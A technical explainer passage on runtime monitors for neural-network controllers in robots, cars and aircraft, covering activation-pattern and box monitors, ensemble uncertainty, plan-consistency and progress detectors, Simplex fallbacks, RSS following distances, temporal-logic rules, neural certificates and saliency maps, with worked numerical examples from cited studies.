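Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used this to build an early monitor for a network that classifies German traffic signs. After training, they ran the training images through the network again. For each image the network classified correctly, they recorded which neurons in a late layer were on and stored this pattern under the sign's class. During operation, when the network classifies a sign as a stop sign, the monitor checks whether the current pattern matches one stored for stop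 signs and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

Requiring an exact match would cause many false alarms, because two photographs of the same sign rarely produce the same pattern. The monitor therefore accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most *γ* neurons. If the stored pattern is 10110 and *γ* is 1, the monitor accepts 10010, which differs in one place, and rejects 10001, which differs in three. Cheng and colleagues monitored 21 of the layer's 84 neurons, choosing those with the most influence on the result. These neurons can form about 2.1 million patterns, and with *γ* = 3 each stored pattern covers 1,562 of them.

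The team built this monitor for the stop sign only and tried four settings.

| Neurons allowed to differ (*γ*) | Images that triggered an alarm | Alarms on real misclassifications |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At the last setting, more than half of the alarms were justified, although the network misclassified only 3.27 per cent of all traffic signs. But the sample was probably small. All the percentages fit a test with 240 images, in which alarms fell from 79 to 11 and justified alarms from 8 to 6. If so, the higher tolerance removed 66 false alarms but missed two more errors. With only 11 alarms, a single image would change the final percentage by nine points. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many misclassified images triggered no alarm, so the missed-detection rate is unknown.

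### Storing a range for each neuron

An on/off pattern does not record how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead stores the smallest and largest value each neuron reached on correctly classified training images. These limits form a rectangle for two neurons and a box with one dimension per neuron for more.

In their worked example, the training images of one class give two neurons the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns a new image to this class and the values are (0.45, 0.47), the monitor accepts the result. If they are (0.45, 0.30), the second value is outside the box and the monitor raises an alarm. An on/off monitor would accept both images, because both neurons are on in each case.

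Boxes also take little memory and computation. Each one stores two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images. On a laptop, the box monitor checked 10,000 images of handwritten digits in about two seconds while monitoring four layers. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons, and it ran out of memory when Henzinger and colleagues tried to cover all 84 neurons of a larger layer.

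A box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points, three near one corner of a box and two near the opposite corner. Two smaller boxes around these groups cover an eighth of the large box's area. With the large box, the monitor would accept an unfamiliar image whose values fall in the middle. To avoid this, Henzinger and colleagues sort the training values into clusters and draw a box around each.

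Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the cases that the network got wrong. Their monitor accepts an input that falls only in a box of correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if it falls in both kinds of box, and rejects everything else. If the monitor marks many inputs as uncertain, that suggests this layer does not separate the network's right decisions from its wrong ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix this.

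All three teams worked with classifiers. Henzinger and colleagues named neural controllers as a future application, but a controller that outputs a steering angle or a path has no classes under which to store patterns. Engineers could group the training data by manoeuvre, though the borders between manoeuvres, such as a slight bend and a turn, would be arbitrary.

### Disagreement between networks

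Another approach is to measure how uncertain the output is. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task, typically from different random starting values. Training pushes these networks towards the same output on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs nothing does, so their outputs tend to spread out. For *M* networks with outputs *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and average *ā*, a monitor can use the standard deviation:

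*u* = √[(1 / *M*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²]

Suppose five networks output steering angles of 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.0° and 2.1°. The average is 2° and the standard deviation is 0.06°. In an unfamiliar scene, they might output −6°, −1°, 2°, 5° and 10°. The average is still 2°, but the standard deviation is 5.4°, so a monitor with a threshold of 1° would raise an alarm.

Gal and Ghahramani proposed a method that needs only one network. It runs the same input through the network several times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time (a technique called dropout), and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

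An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much training, memory and computation as one. For π0.5, an openly available vision-language-action model for robots with 3.6 billion parameters, that would mean storing 18 billion parameters. Running one network repeatedly avoids the extra training and memory but not the extra computation. At NVIDIA's reported 99 milliseconds per plan, five passes in a row would take about half a second, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. Running the passes in parallel shortens the delay but needs more powerful hardware.

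Many robot controllers generate their plans partly at random, so a monitor can also draw several plans from one network without switching off any neurons. This still takes a lot of computation. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier detectors with 32 samples at every step, but had to run them on recordings because the detectors were too slow to keep up with the robot.

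A wide spread among such samples can be harmless, as when some plans pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. Many failures also produce no unusual spread. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes simulated tests in which a monitor based on this spread detected only 26 per cent of failures on a task where two robots had to close a box.

### Comparing one plan with the next

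Such a robot typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. The unused part of the old plan overlaps in time with the start of the new one. If the overlapping parts repeatedly differ by a wide margin, the controller may be switching between incompatible plans.

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and colleagues at Stanford published in 2024, uses this overlap. At each step it draws a batch of plans from the controller and calculates a statistical distance *D* between the new batch and the previous one, for the moments that both cover. Comparing whole batches reduces the false alarms that would occur if one random draw went left and the next went right. Sentinel then adds up the distances since the start of the task:

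*η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ

It raises an alarm when *η* exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of successful runs stay below. The team set this threshold using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one, and needed no failed runs.

In the box-closing task, the team included box sizes outside the training data. The consistency check detected 99 per cent of all failures and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, the alarm came after 14.7 seconds on average. Monitors that compared image features with those of successful runs raised an alarm in every run with an unfamiliar box, even though the robots succeeded in 41 per cent of those runs.

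VLA-FAIL reduces the computation by comparing single plans. It takes the average distance between the robot's gripper positions in the old and new plans and divides it by how far the gripper moves in the new plan, because a deviation of one centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. For example, if the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres along one axis at the next three moments, and the new plan puts it at 10.1, 11.1 and 12.0, the average difference is 0.067 centimetres, the range of movement is 1.9 centimetres, and the score is 0.035. If the new positions are 8, 7 and 6 instead, the average difference is 4 centimetres, the range is 2, and the score is 2.

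A controller sometimes changes its plan for a good reason, so VLA-FAIL smooths the score to prevent false alarms, although this also delays correct ones. Each smoothed score is 10 per cent of the current value plus 90 per cent of the previous smoothed score. A single jump from 0.035 to 2 raises the smoothed score to only 0.23, while ten steps in a row at 2 raise it to about 1.3.

VLA-FAIL combines this score with the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the features just before the controller's output, and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. The distance needs no classes, so it suits a controller better than stored patterns do. These controllers turn random noise into a plan, so the features would vary even if the scene stayed the same. To prevent this, Seligmann and colleagues calculate the features with the same noise every time. The whole monitor adds 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds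 π0.5 takes to produce a plan, and 3 milliseconds to the 136 milliseconds a second controller, X-VLA, takes.

The team tested both controllers on six real robot tasks, with about 80 runs for each, and trained the monitor without failure examples. They measured detection by the area under the curve of precision against the share of failures detected, which is 1 for a perfect detector. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.63 and 1.00. The plan comparison alone scored higher than the combined monitor in five of the 12 combinations of task and controller, and lower in four. Adding the distance helped more with timing, as the combined monitor did better in eight of the 12 on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

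How well plan consistency works depends heavily on the controller. Seligmann and colleagues also tested Sentinel's consistency check in a large simulated benchmark, where on average it was the best of six detectors for X-VLA and the worst for π0.5. Engineers would therefore have to re-evaluate the check whenever they replace or retrain the controller.

### Scoring features and learning from failures

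Three detectors from 2025 detect failures in different ways. FAIL-Detect learns the distribution of features in successful runs and scores how improbable new features are. FIPER combines two scores. The first comes from a small network trained to imitate a fixed random network on familiar observations, so a large imitation error indicates that a new observation is unfamiliar. The second measures how widely the controller's sampled plans spread. SAFE trains a small classifier on both successful and failed runs to estimate from the controller's features whether the current run will fail.

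In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared all three with their new detector. They used 600 runs of π0.5 across six simulated tasks and 120 runs across six tasks on a real Franka arm, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. Half of the runs in each set failed.

Progress Probes estimates how much of the task remains. In a successful run of length *T*, the remaining share at time *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*, so the training labels can be computed without human annotation. A linear model learns to predict this share from the controller's features. During operation, the monitor takes the predicted share and subtracts the share that would normally remain at that time, based on the average length of successful runs. If successful runs average 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. A prediction of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, which means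 the robot is behind schedule.

The table shows how well each detector distinguished moments after a failure from normal ones. Each value is the probability that a random moment after a failure scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The results for unseen tasks come from detectors trained on three of the simulated tasks and tested on the other three.

| Detector | Needs failure examples | Simulation | Unseen tasks in simulation | Real arm |
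|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple version | Yes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| SAFE, version with memory | Yes | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| FAIL-Detect, on the controller's features | No | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar observations | No | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, spread of plans | No | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Sentinel, plan consistency only | No | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Progress Probes | No | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

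The last column shows the plain average of the six task results. Bhardwaj and colleagues report different averages, which put Progress Probes first with 0.78, but these do not match their own results for the individual tasks. FAIL-Detect did best on the real arm by the plain averages. Each task had only 20 runs, so small differences mean little. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing detector, who tested FIPER's two scores separately although FIPER's designers intended them to work together.

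On unseen tasks, the two detectors that score unfamiliarity fell almost to chance. They probably score a new task as unfamiliar whether the controller succeeds or fails. SAFE did much better than these two in simulation but did poorly on the real arm, so training on failure examples did not guarantee a better detector.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured detection rates in simulation for some of the detectors, using a threshold that gave false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs.

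| Detector | Failures detected by the halfway point | Failures detected by the end | Average time of the alarm, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple version | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Progress Probes | 19% | 64% | 60% |

In a 30-second run, the fastest of these would raise its alarm after about 16 seconds on average. These times count from the start of the run, so the detection delay would be shorter. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report that delay, and they give no detection times for FAIL-Detect or FIPER.

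Progress Probes also works partly as a timer. Once a run has lasted longer than the average successful run, the expected remaining share becomes negative, so the score rises even if the features indicate that the task is complete. At one and a half times that length, the score would be 0.5. A simple time limit would therefore catch some of the same failures, but the paper does not compare the method with one.

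Another of the team's experiments suggests that a monitor reading π0.5's features relies largely on what the camera shows. They applied the same method to PaliGemma, the general vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, which had never learned to control a robot. Its features distinguished failed from successful runs with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for those of π0.5, so learning to control a robot did improve the features.

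### When the controller is consistently and confidently wrong

Suppose a robot should put a cup on a shelf but stops in front of it and stays there. Each new plan tells it to stand still, so successive plans match. Because the human operators often paused at this point in the demonstrations, five networks trained on them may all output a command to wait, and the pattern of active neurons is familiar. Monitors that check for inconsistent plans, disagreement between networks or unfamiliar activations would all miss this failure.

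Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit in VLA-FAIL, which can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. Agia tested Sentinel's consistency check in two simulated tasks, where the robots mostly failed by stalling, drifting away or otherwise making no progress. The check detected only 44 per cent of these failures.

Sentinel therefore has a separate check of task progress. A vision-language model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the robot as failing or not. With this check, Sentinel detected 93 per cent of the failures, but its false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The improvement comes from using the task description and time limit, which the consistency score does not include.

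The team also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the progress check.

| Monitor | Failures detected, of 10 | False alarms, of 10 successful runs | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency | 8 | 1 | 9.8 s |
| Task progress | 9 | 0 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 | 1 | 9.6 s |

The progress check was slow, taking 14 seconds on average to query GPT-4o over the internet. Agia argues that this is acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response, while the faster consistency check covers erratic movements. GPT-4o also needed the whole video, since it classified every run of the box-closing task as a failure when given only the latest image. Even with the video it made mistakes. In the same task, adding the progress check raised the false-alarm rate from 6 to 13 per cent, although the consistency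 check had already found almost all of the failures.

Progress Probes also measures task progress, but from the controller's own features, so it is less independent of the controller. If those features do not register a spilled coffee bean, the probe cannot detect the spill either. On the real coffee-pouring task it scored 0.26, far worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the beans take up too little of the image to change the features much. Yet the probe scored 0.84 on the same task when they left that task out of its training, which shows how unstable results from 20 runs can be.

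A progress check works for tasks with a visible goal and a typical duration. It could detect a car that has stopped for no reason, but not one that drives through a red light, because that car is still moving towards its destination.

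## Checking planned actions and handing over to a fallback

A monitor can catch a controller that is consistently and confidently wrong by comparing the controller's planned action with an independent requirement, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. An alarm is useful only if the fallback controller can still prevent the accident, so engineers have to design the check and the fallback together.

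### The Simplex architecture

Many systems with a fallback follow the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller, here the learned one, with a simpler fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used it to try out new control software on running systems, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). They have to show that the fallback is safe in every state in which it might take over and that the monitor always switches in time, but they don't have to prove anything about the learned controller.

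A shield corrects single actions instead of handing over control. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two types. A post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it, while a pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the options before the controller chooses. To compute a shield, engineers need a model of everything around the system that matters for safety. They then search for the actions after which an accident can always be avoided, whatever the surroundings do. This works for a robot with a handful of possible moves, but in a large environment the table of safe actions becomes unmanageable. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, no general method can find the least restrictive shield, so engineers use simpler and more cautious rules.

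### How late the switch can act

Many older runtime checks intervene only when a system is about to break a rule, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that this may be too late. Control has to pass to the fallback while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and the fallback brakes at a rate *b*. The car needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. If a time *τ* passes before the brakes act, the distance *d* to the obstacle has to satisfy

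*d* > *vτ* + *v*² / 2*b*

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, or 60 metres if there is a half-second delay before braking. With that delay, a monitor that raised the alarm 55 metres from an obstacle would correctly detect the danger, but the car would still hit the obstacle at 23 km/h.

In most systems, several quantities matter together. Engineers often approximate the recoverable region by an ellipsoid:

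*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

Here *x* lists the deviations from the desired state, and the matrix *P* sets how much each one counts. For a pole that a motor keeps upright, the left-hand side might be (angle / 10°)² + (angular speed / 50° per second)². If the pole leans by 6° and falls at 20° per second, the sum is 0.52 and the fallback can recover. If it falls at 40° per second from the same angle, the sum is 1, which is the limit.

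The monitor also has to allow for the delay before the fallback acts. If every deviation can grow by 10 per cent in that time, the index can grow by 21 per cent, so the monitor has to switch when the index reaches 0.83 instead of 1. A slow monitor therefore has to interrupt the learned controller more often.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured the effect of late detection on mission success. They injected faulty high-level commands into a driving simulation, such as commands to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area, and ran 108 episodes with each monitor. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. One monitor checked whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule. It detected 41 per cent of the failing missions but often intervened too late, so the success rate stayed at 44 per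 cent. Another monitor, which predicted the consequences of each command before the car carried it out, detected 59 per cent of the failing missions and raised the success rate to 73 per cent.

Three other monitors checked only for collisions and similar dangers. They detected none of the failing missions because the commanded manoeuvres were safe. A rule check can detect only violations of rules that engineers have written down.

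### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems. In each, a single chip runs the learned controller in one isolated section and the monitor and fallback in another. The monitor should therefore keep running if the learned controller crashes or suffers a cyberattack, although both sections depend on the same chip.

The simpler system is a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the rod upright. The learned controller is a network with 769 parameters, which the team trained in simulation. The fallback is a classical controller that sets the motor voltage in proportion to the deviations.

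Nesti and colleagues estimated the region from which the fallback can recover as an ellipsoid. The monitor calculates the index every 2 milliseconds, and the fallback takes over when the index reaches 1. Control returns to the network only when the index has dropped below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the fallback brought it back. The team shows this recovery in a recording but does not report a success rate over repeated trials.

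The safety argument has a gap because the monitor tests only the current state, and one bad command could move the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. The monitor should test the predicted next state instead. The team left this prediction out because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also considered the ellipsoid much smaller than the true recoverable region. They simulated states on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the pendulum's properties by 5 per cent, and the fallback recovered from every state they tested. This is good evidence for one pendulum, but it does not provide the guarantee that the architecture can offer in principle.

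The timing margin is also small. The monitor treats a missing network output as a fault, and the slowest output in 10,000 measurements took 3.976 milliseconds to arrive, in a control cycle of 4 milliseconds.

The other system is a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor uses lidar to measure the distance to obstacles ahead and at 45° to either side. The fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three safety zones and to 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and a human operator has to confirm before the network can drive again.

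When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands to as much as 2 m/s. The zones limited the speed, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a stop. In normal runs, the two speed limits had no effect because the network could not command more than 1 m/s.

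The team kept the side zones small because the corridor is only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops.

### A safe distance to the car ahead

On the road, a monitor needs a rule that allows for what other drivers might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the supplier Mobileye, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its following distance assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind continues to accelerate during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately:

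*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car ahead and *ρ* the reaction time. The car behind accelerates at no more than *a* and then brakes at no less than *b*, while the car ahead brakes at no more than *c*. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then covers another 55.1 metres while braking to a stop. The car ahead needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres.

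The monitor can apply the formula to every point on a planned path. Suppose the gap is 45 metres, which is currently safe, and the plan is to accelerate at 1 m/s² while the car ahead keeps its speed. After 0.8 seconds, the gap would be 44.7 metres and the required distance would be 45.1 metres, so the monitor can reject the plan before the car becomes unsafe.

Any delay in the monitor counts towards the reaction time. An extra tenth of a second raises the required distance from 40.4 to 43.5 metres.

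The result depends even more on the assumed braking. If the car behind could also rely on braking at 8 m/s², 12.8 metres would be enough. On ice, where it might manage only 2 m/s², it would need 95.5 metres. A monitor with a fixed braking value would therefore accept dangerous paths in winter if the value was set for dry roads, or raise false alarms in summer if it was set for ice.

### Rules about time on a taxiing aircraft

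A monitor can check a distance rule at a single moment, but other requirements concern how long something lasts or how often it happens. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "within nine seconds".

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) uses it to monitor an aircraft in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error from camera images, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. If a rule fails, a switch can replace the network with a fallback, such as estimating the position from the aircraft's recent movement, or stopping and contacting a remote operator. The rules include the following.

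| Rule | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| While taxiing, the speed is always between 0 and 5 m/s | An aircraft that rolls backwards or too fast |
| The estimated heading error does not stay outside ±10° for 2 seconds | A lasting error, but not a brief glitch |
| No more than three brief glitches occur in 20 seconds | An unstable output |
| The aircraft covers 90 per cent of the runway within about five minutes | An aircraft that has stopped making progress |

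Such rules need little computation. For the heading rule, the monitor only has to count consecutive bad readings. At ten readings a second, it raises the alarm at the twentieth.

Waiting before raising an alarm uses up some of the safety margin. Another of the team's rules should raise an alarm if a heading error above 10° lasts for more than ten seconds. At 5 m/s and an error of 10°, the aircraft would drift 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds. The team allowed a deviation of 40 feet (12.2 metres) in much of their analysis.

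The rules can also contain mistakes. The published formula for this one requires the error to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less. A reading of 9° breaks the formula as written, so the monitor would raise a false alarm whenever the aircraft passed through 9° while correcting its heading.

The team used simulated failures to design a rule for dirt on the camera lens. A dark spot near the horizon or the front wheel could make the network fail, but in many other places it did no harm. The monitor therefore weights each blocked area by its position and then checks whether the blockage persists. This avoids a weakness of reconstruction error, which weights every pixel equally.

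He and colleagues do not report how many failures their rules detected or how many false alarms the rules raised, so the study demonstrates the method but does not show how reliable it is.

### Checking a learned safety certificate

Engineers may find it hard to write a rule for a complex movement, such as flying a drone through traffic. Some researchers therefore train a second network, called a certificate, together with the controller. A common type is the barrier function, which assigns a number *B* to every state. *B* must be negative in all unsafe states and at least zero in all starting states. It must also not fall too fast while it is positive or zero. In a simple form, this condition is

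d*B*/d*t* + *B* ≥ 0

If the condition always holds, *B* cannot fall below its starting value times e⁻ᵗ, so it never becomes negative and the system stays safe. When *B* is 2, the condition allows it to fall at 1.5 per second but not at 2.5, so a monitor that checks the condition can raise an alarm while the system is still safe.

But the certificate is also a trained network and may be wrong. Checking it in advance for every possible state can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reports that an existing tool took about four minutes to check a network with four layers of eight neurons, and had not finished after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

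Their monitor instead checks the certificate during operation, and only for states that the system could reach soon. It needs a model of how the system moves and the limits on its commands, but no access to the controller. If the fallback needs time *h* and the monitor reads the state every *ε*, the check has to cover the next 2*ε* + *h*. One interval allows for the calculation and the other for the wait until the next result. With readings every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs five seconds, the check has to cover the next 5.2 seconds.

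The team tested this in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. One of the certificates was known to be faulty. The monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second look-ahead, and in 181 with a 20-second look-ahead. A longer look-ahead also includes more states that the satellite would never have reached, so some of these warnings may have been unnecessary, but the team does not report how many.

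Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond interval, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues also caution that checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the fallback may act too late even if the check finishes in time.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger's *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) shows that a learned certificate can perform poorly even when the controller is mostly safe. A simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 others kept out of unsafe positions 94 per cent of the time, but its certificate satisfied the condition on the fall of *B* only 45 per cent of the time. A monitor that enforced this condition would have been in alarm for more than half of the flight.

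Using the alarms to retrain both networks raised the share of safe time to 99.1 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent when retraining used only states that were actually unsafe. After retraining, the condition held about 91 per cent of the time, so alarms would still have been active for far longer than the drone was in danger. These results support using certificate alarms to improve a controller before release more than they support acting on every alarm in flight.

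### RAIM for a neural landing system

A monitor can also test a network's output against known geometry. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) do this for an aircraft approaching a runway by adapting RAIM, the consistency check used in GPS receivers.

The network marks the four corners of the runway in a camera image and estimates a standard deviation for each coordinate. The computer then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these corners. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position and orientation, and compares these points with the network's output. As in RAIM, the monitor rejects the whole set of corners if the sum of squared differences, scaled by the estimated standard deviations, is above a threshold.

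The redundancy comes from the runway, whose corners have known coordinates. The four corners provide eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation make up only six unknowns. This leaves two degrees of freedom, so the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is 9.21.

In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fits such a runway, so the differences are large. The team simulated this error across their validation images. The sums for normal images closely followed the expected distribution, and the sums for images with the error were clearly separate from them. The team do not report detection or false-alarm rates, and they tested only this type of error. They cropped every image around the runway beforehand, so the test does not cover a failure to find the runway.

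The threshold is reliable only if the network estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The team found these estimates slightly too small and suggested increasing the standard deviations by about 20 per cent. Without this correction, a threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce a rate of about 4 per cent. Estimates that are too large reduce false alarms but can hide a real error. This could happen on unfamiliar images, where the network's uncertainty estimates are least reliable.

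As with GPS, the check misses errors that are consistent with each other, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, those corners would fit a plausible but wrong aircraft position.

### When the check shares the controller's perception

A rule check can be logically correct and still fail because its inputs are wrong. If the camera system measures a gap of 35 metres as 42, the following-distance check will accept it, although the car needs 40.4. If a network classifies a stationary lorry as moving at 20 m/s, the check will require only 40.4 metres instead of 65.4. If the network does not detect the lorry, the check cannot take it into account.

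Several of the monitors described above have this weakness. The taxiing aircraft's heading rules use the network's estimate, so they all pass if the network steadily reports an error of 2° when the real error is 12°. The rover's monitor and its learned controller use the same three lidar distances, so a glass door that the laser passes through could mislead both. The landing monitor is more independent because the runway's coordinates come from a survey, but the corners still come from one network and one image.

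Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that any monitor applying rules about objects and distances needs a description of the scene derived from sensor data, and that perception errors carry over into that description. They recommend that perception components pass on their uncertainty and report "unknown" when they cannot identify an object reliably. The monitor could then treat an unidentified object as an obstacle. If the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the monitor still needs a separate measurement, such as a radar distance.

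### What takes over after an alarm

The best fallback depends on what the vehicle can safely do without the learned controller.

| Situation | Possible fallback | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Train between stations | Brake to a stop | The brakes |
| Aircraft taxiing | Stop and contact an operator | The brakes |
| Aircraft on approach | Climb away and try again | Engines, flight controls and another source of position |
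| Car on a quiet street | Brake to a stop | Brakes and steering |
| Car on a motorway | Hand over to the driver or drive to the hard shoulder | Steering, and a way to detect the lane and other vehicles |

A false alarm on a train usually causes only a delay. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so its fallback must be able to control it for the rest of the flight. A car can stop, but a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, and drivers behind may not expect it to brake.

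When the fallback is a human driver, the handover takes time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a driving simulator, with and without a newspaper to read. When asked to take over in non-urgent situations, they needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 72 metres in 2 seconds and 939 metres in 26 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers responded faster in an emergency and more slowly when holding a phone or other device. Drivers may still lack full control after they put a hand on the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

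A warning just before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes, is therefore of little use. The UN regulation for automated lane-keeping systems normally gives the driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car starts to stop by itself, but it allows the car to start stopping immediately after a severe failure.

If the alarm means that the learned controller's output can no longer be trusted, something else should drive the car during those ten seconds. The gap the car needs depends heavily on what this fallback does. The following-distance formula gives a gap of 125 metres instead of 40.4 if the car simply holds its speed of 20 m/s for five seconds until the driver brakes.

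One option is to follow the last path that passed all the checks. For a controller like Alpamayo-R1, that path covers 6.4 seconds, which is less than the ten seconds a driver may need to take over. Alternatively, at every step the car could prepare a second path that ends at a standstill. Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes five seconds, so this path would fit within the 6.4 seconds. The car would then not depend on the driver, although it might stop in a motorway lane.

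## Testing whether saliency maps can be trusted during operation

Checking the planned path cannot show what produced it. A car may brake correctly because of a pedestrian's shadow rather than the pedestrian, and then fail to brake on an overcast day. A saliency map could reveal this, because it marks the parts of the input that, according to the method, led to the output. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) lists monitoring among five ways explanations could make automated driving safer. But a map can only help if it is faithful, meaning that the network really used the parts it marks.

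### How gradients and masks produce a map

Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a network with output *f* and input *x*, the map is

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*

If *f* = 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, the saliency map is the gradient, (3, 0.1), so the output is 30 times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. In a deep network, the gradient can fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. The SmoothGrad method therefore adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.

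A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If the network already outputs full braking, making the pedestrian slightly fainter doesn't change the output, so the gradient is close to zero even though the pedestrian caused the braking. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the real one. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies it to the planned path of a driving vision-language-action model with seven camera views. The paper compares the maps of two versions of the model only by eye, and notes that researchers have used such maps less for this type of controller.

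Perturbation-based methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, uses D-RISE, a method for object detectors. It applies *N* random masks to the image and adds the masks up, each weighted by the detector's response:

*S* = (1 / *Np*) Σ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) *M*ᵢ

A mask *M*ᵢ is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, and *p* is the probability that a spot stays visible. The value at each spot is roughly the average response over all masks that left it visible. If the response averages 0.6 when a pedestrian's legs are visible and 0.3 when a patch of road is, the legs get a value of 0.6 and the road 0.3. D-RISE needs only inputs and outputs, so it would work on a system whose internals are inaccessible, but it takes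 thousands of runs.

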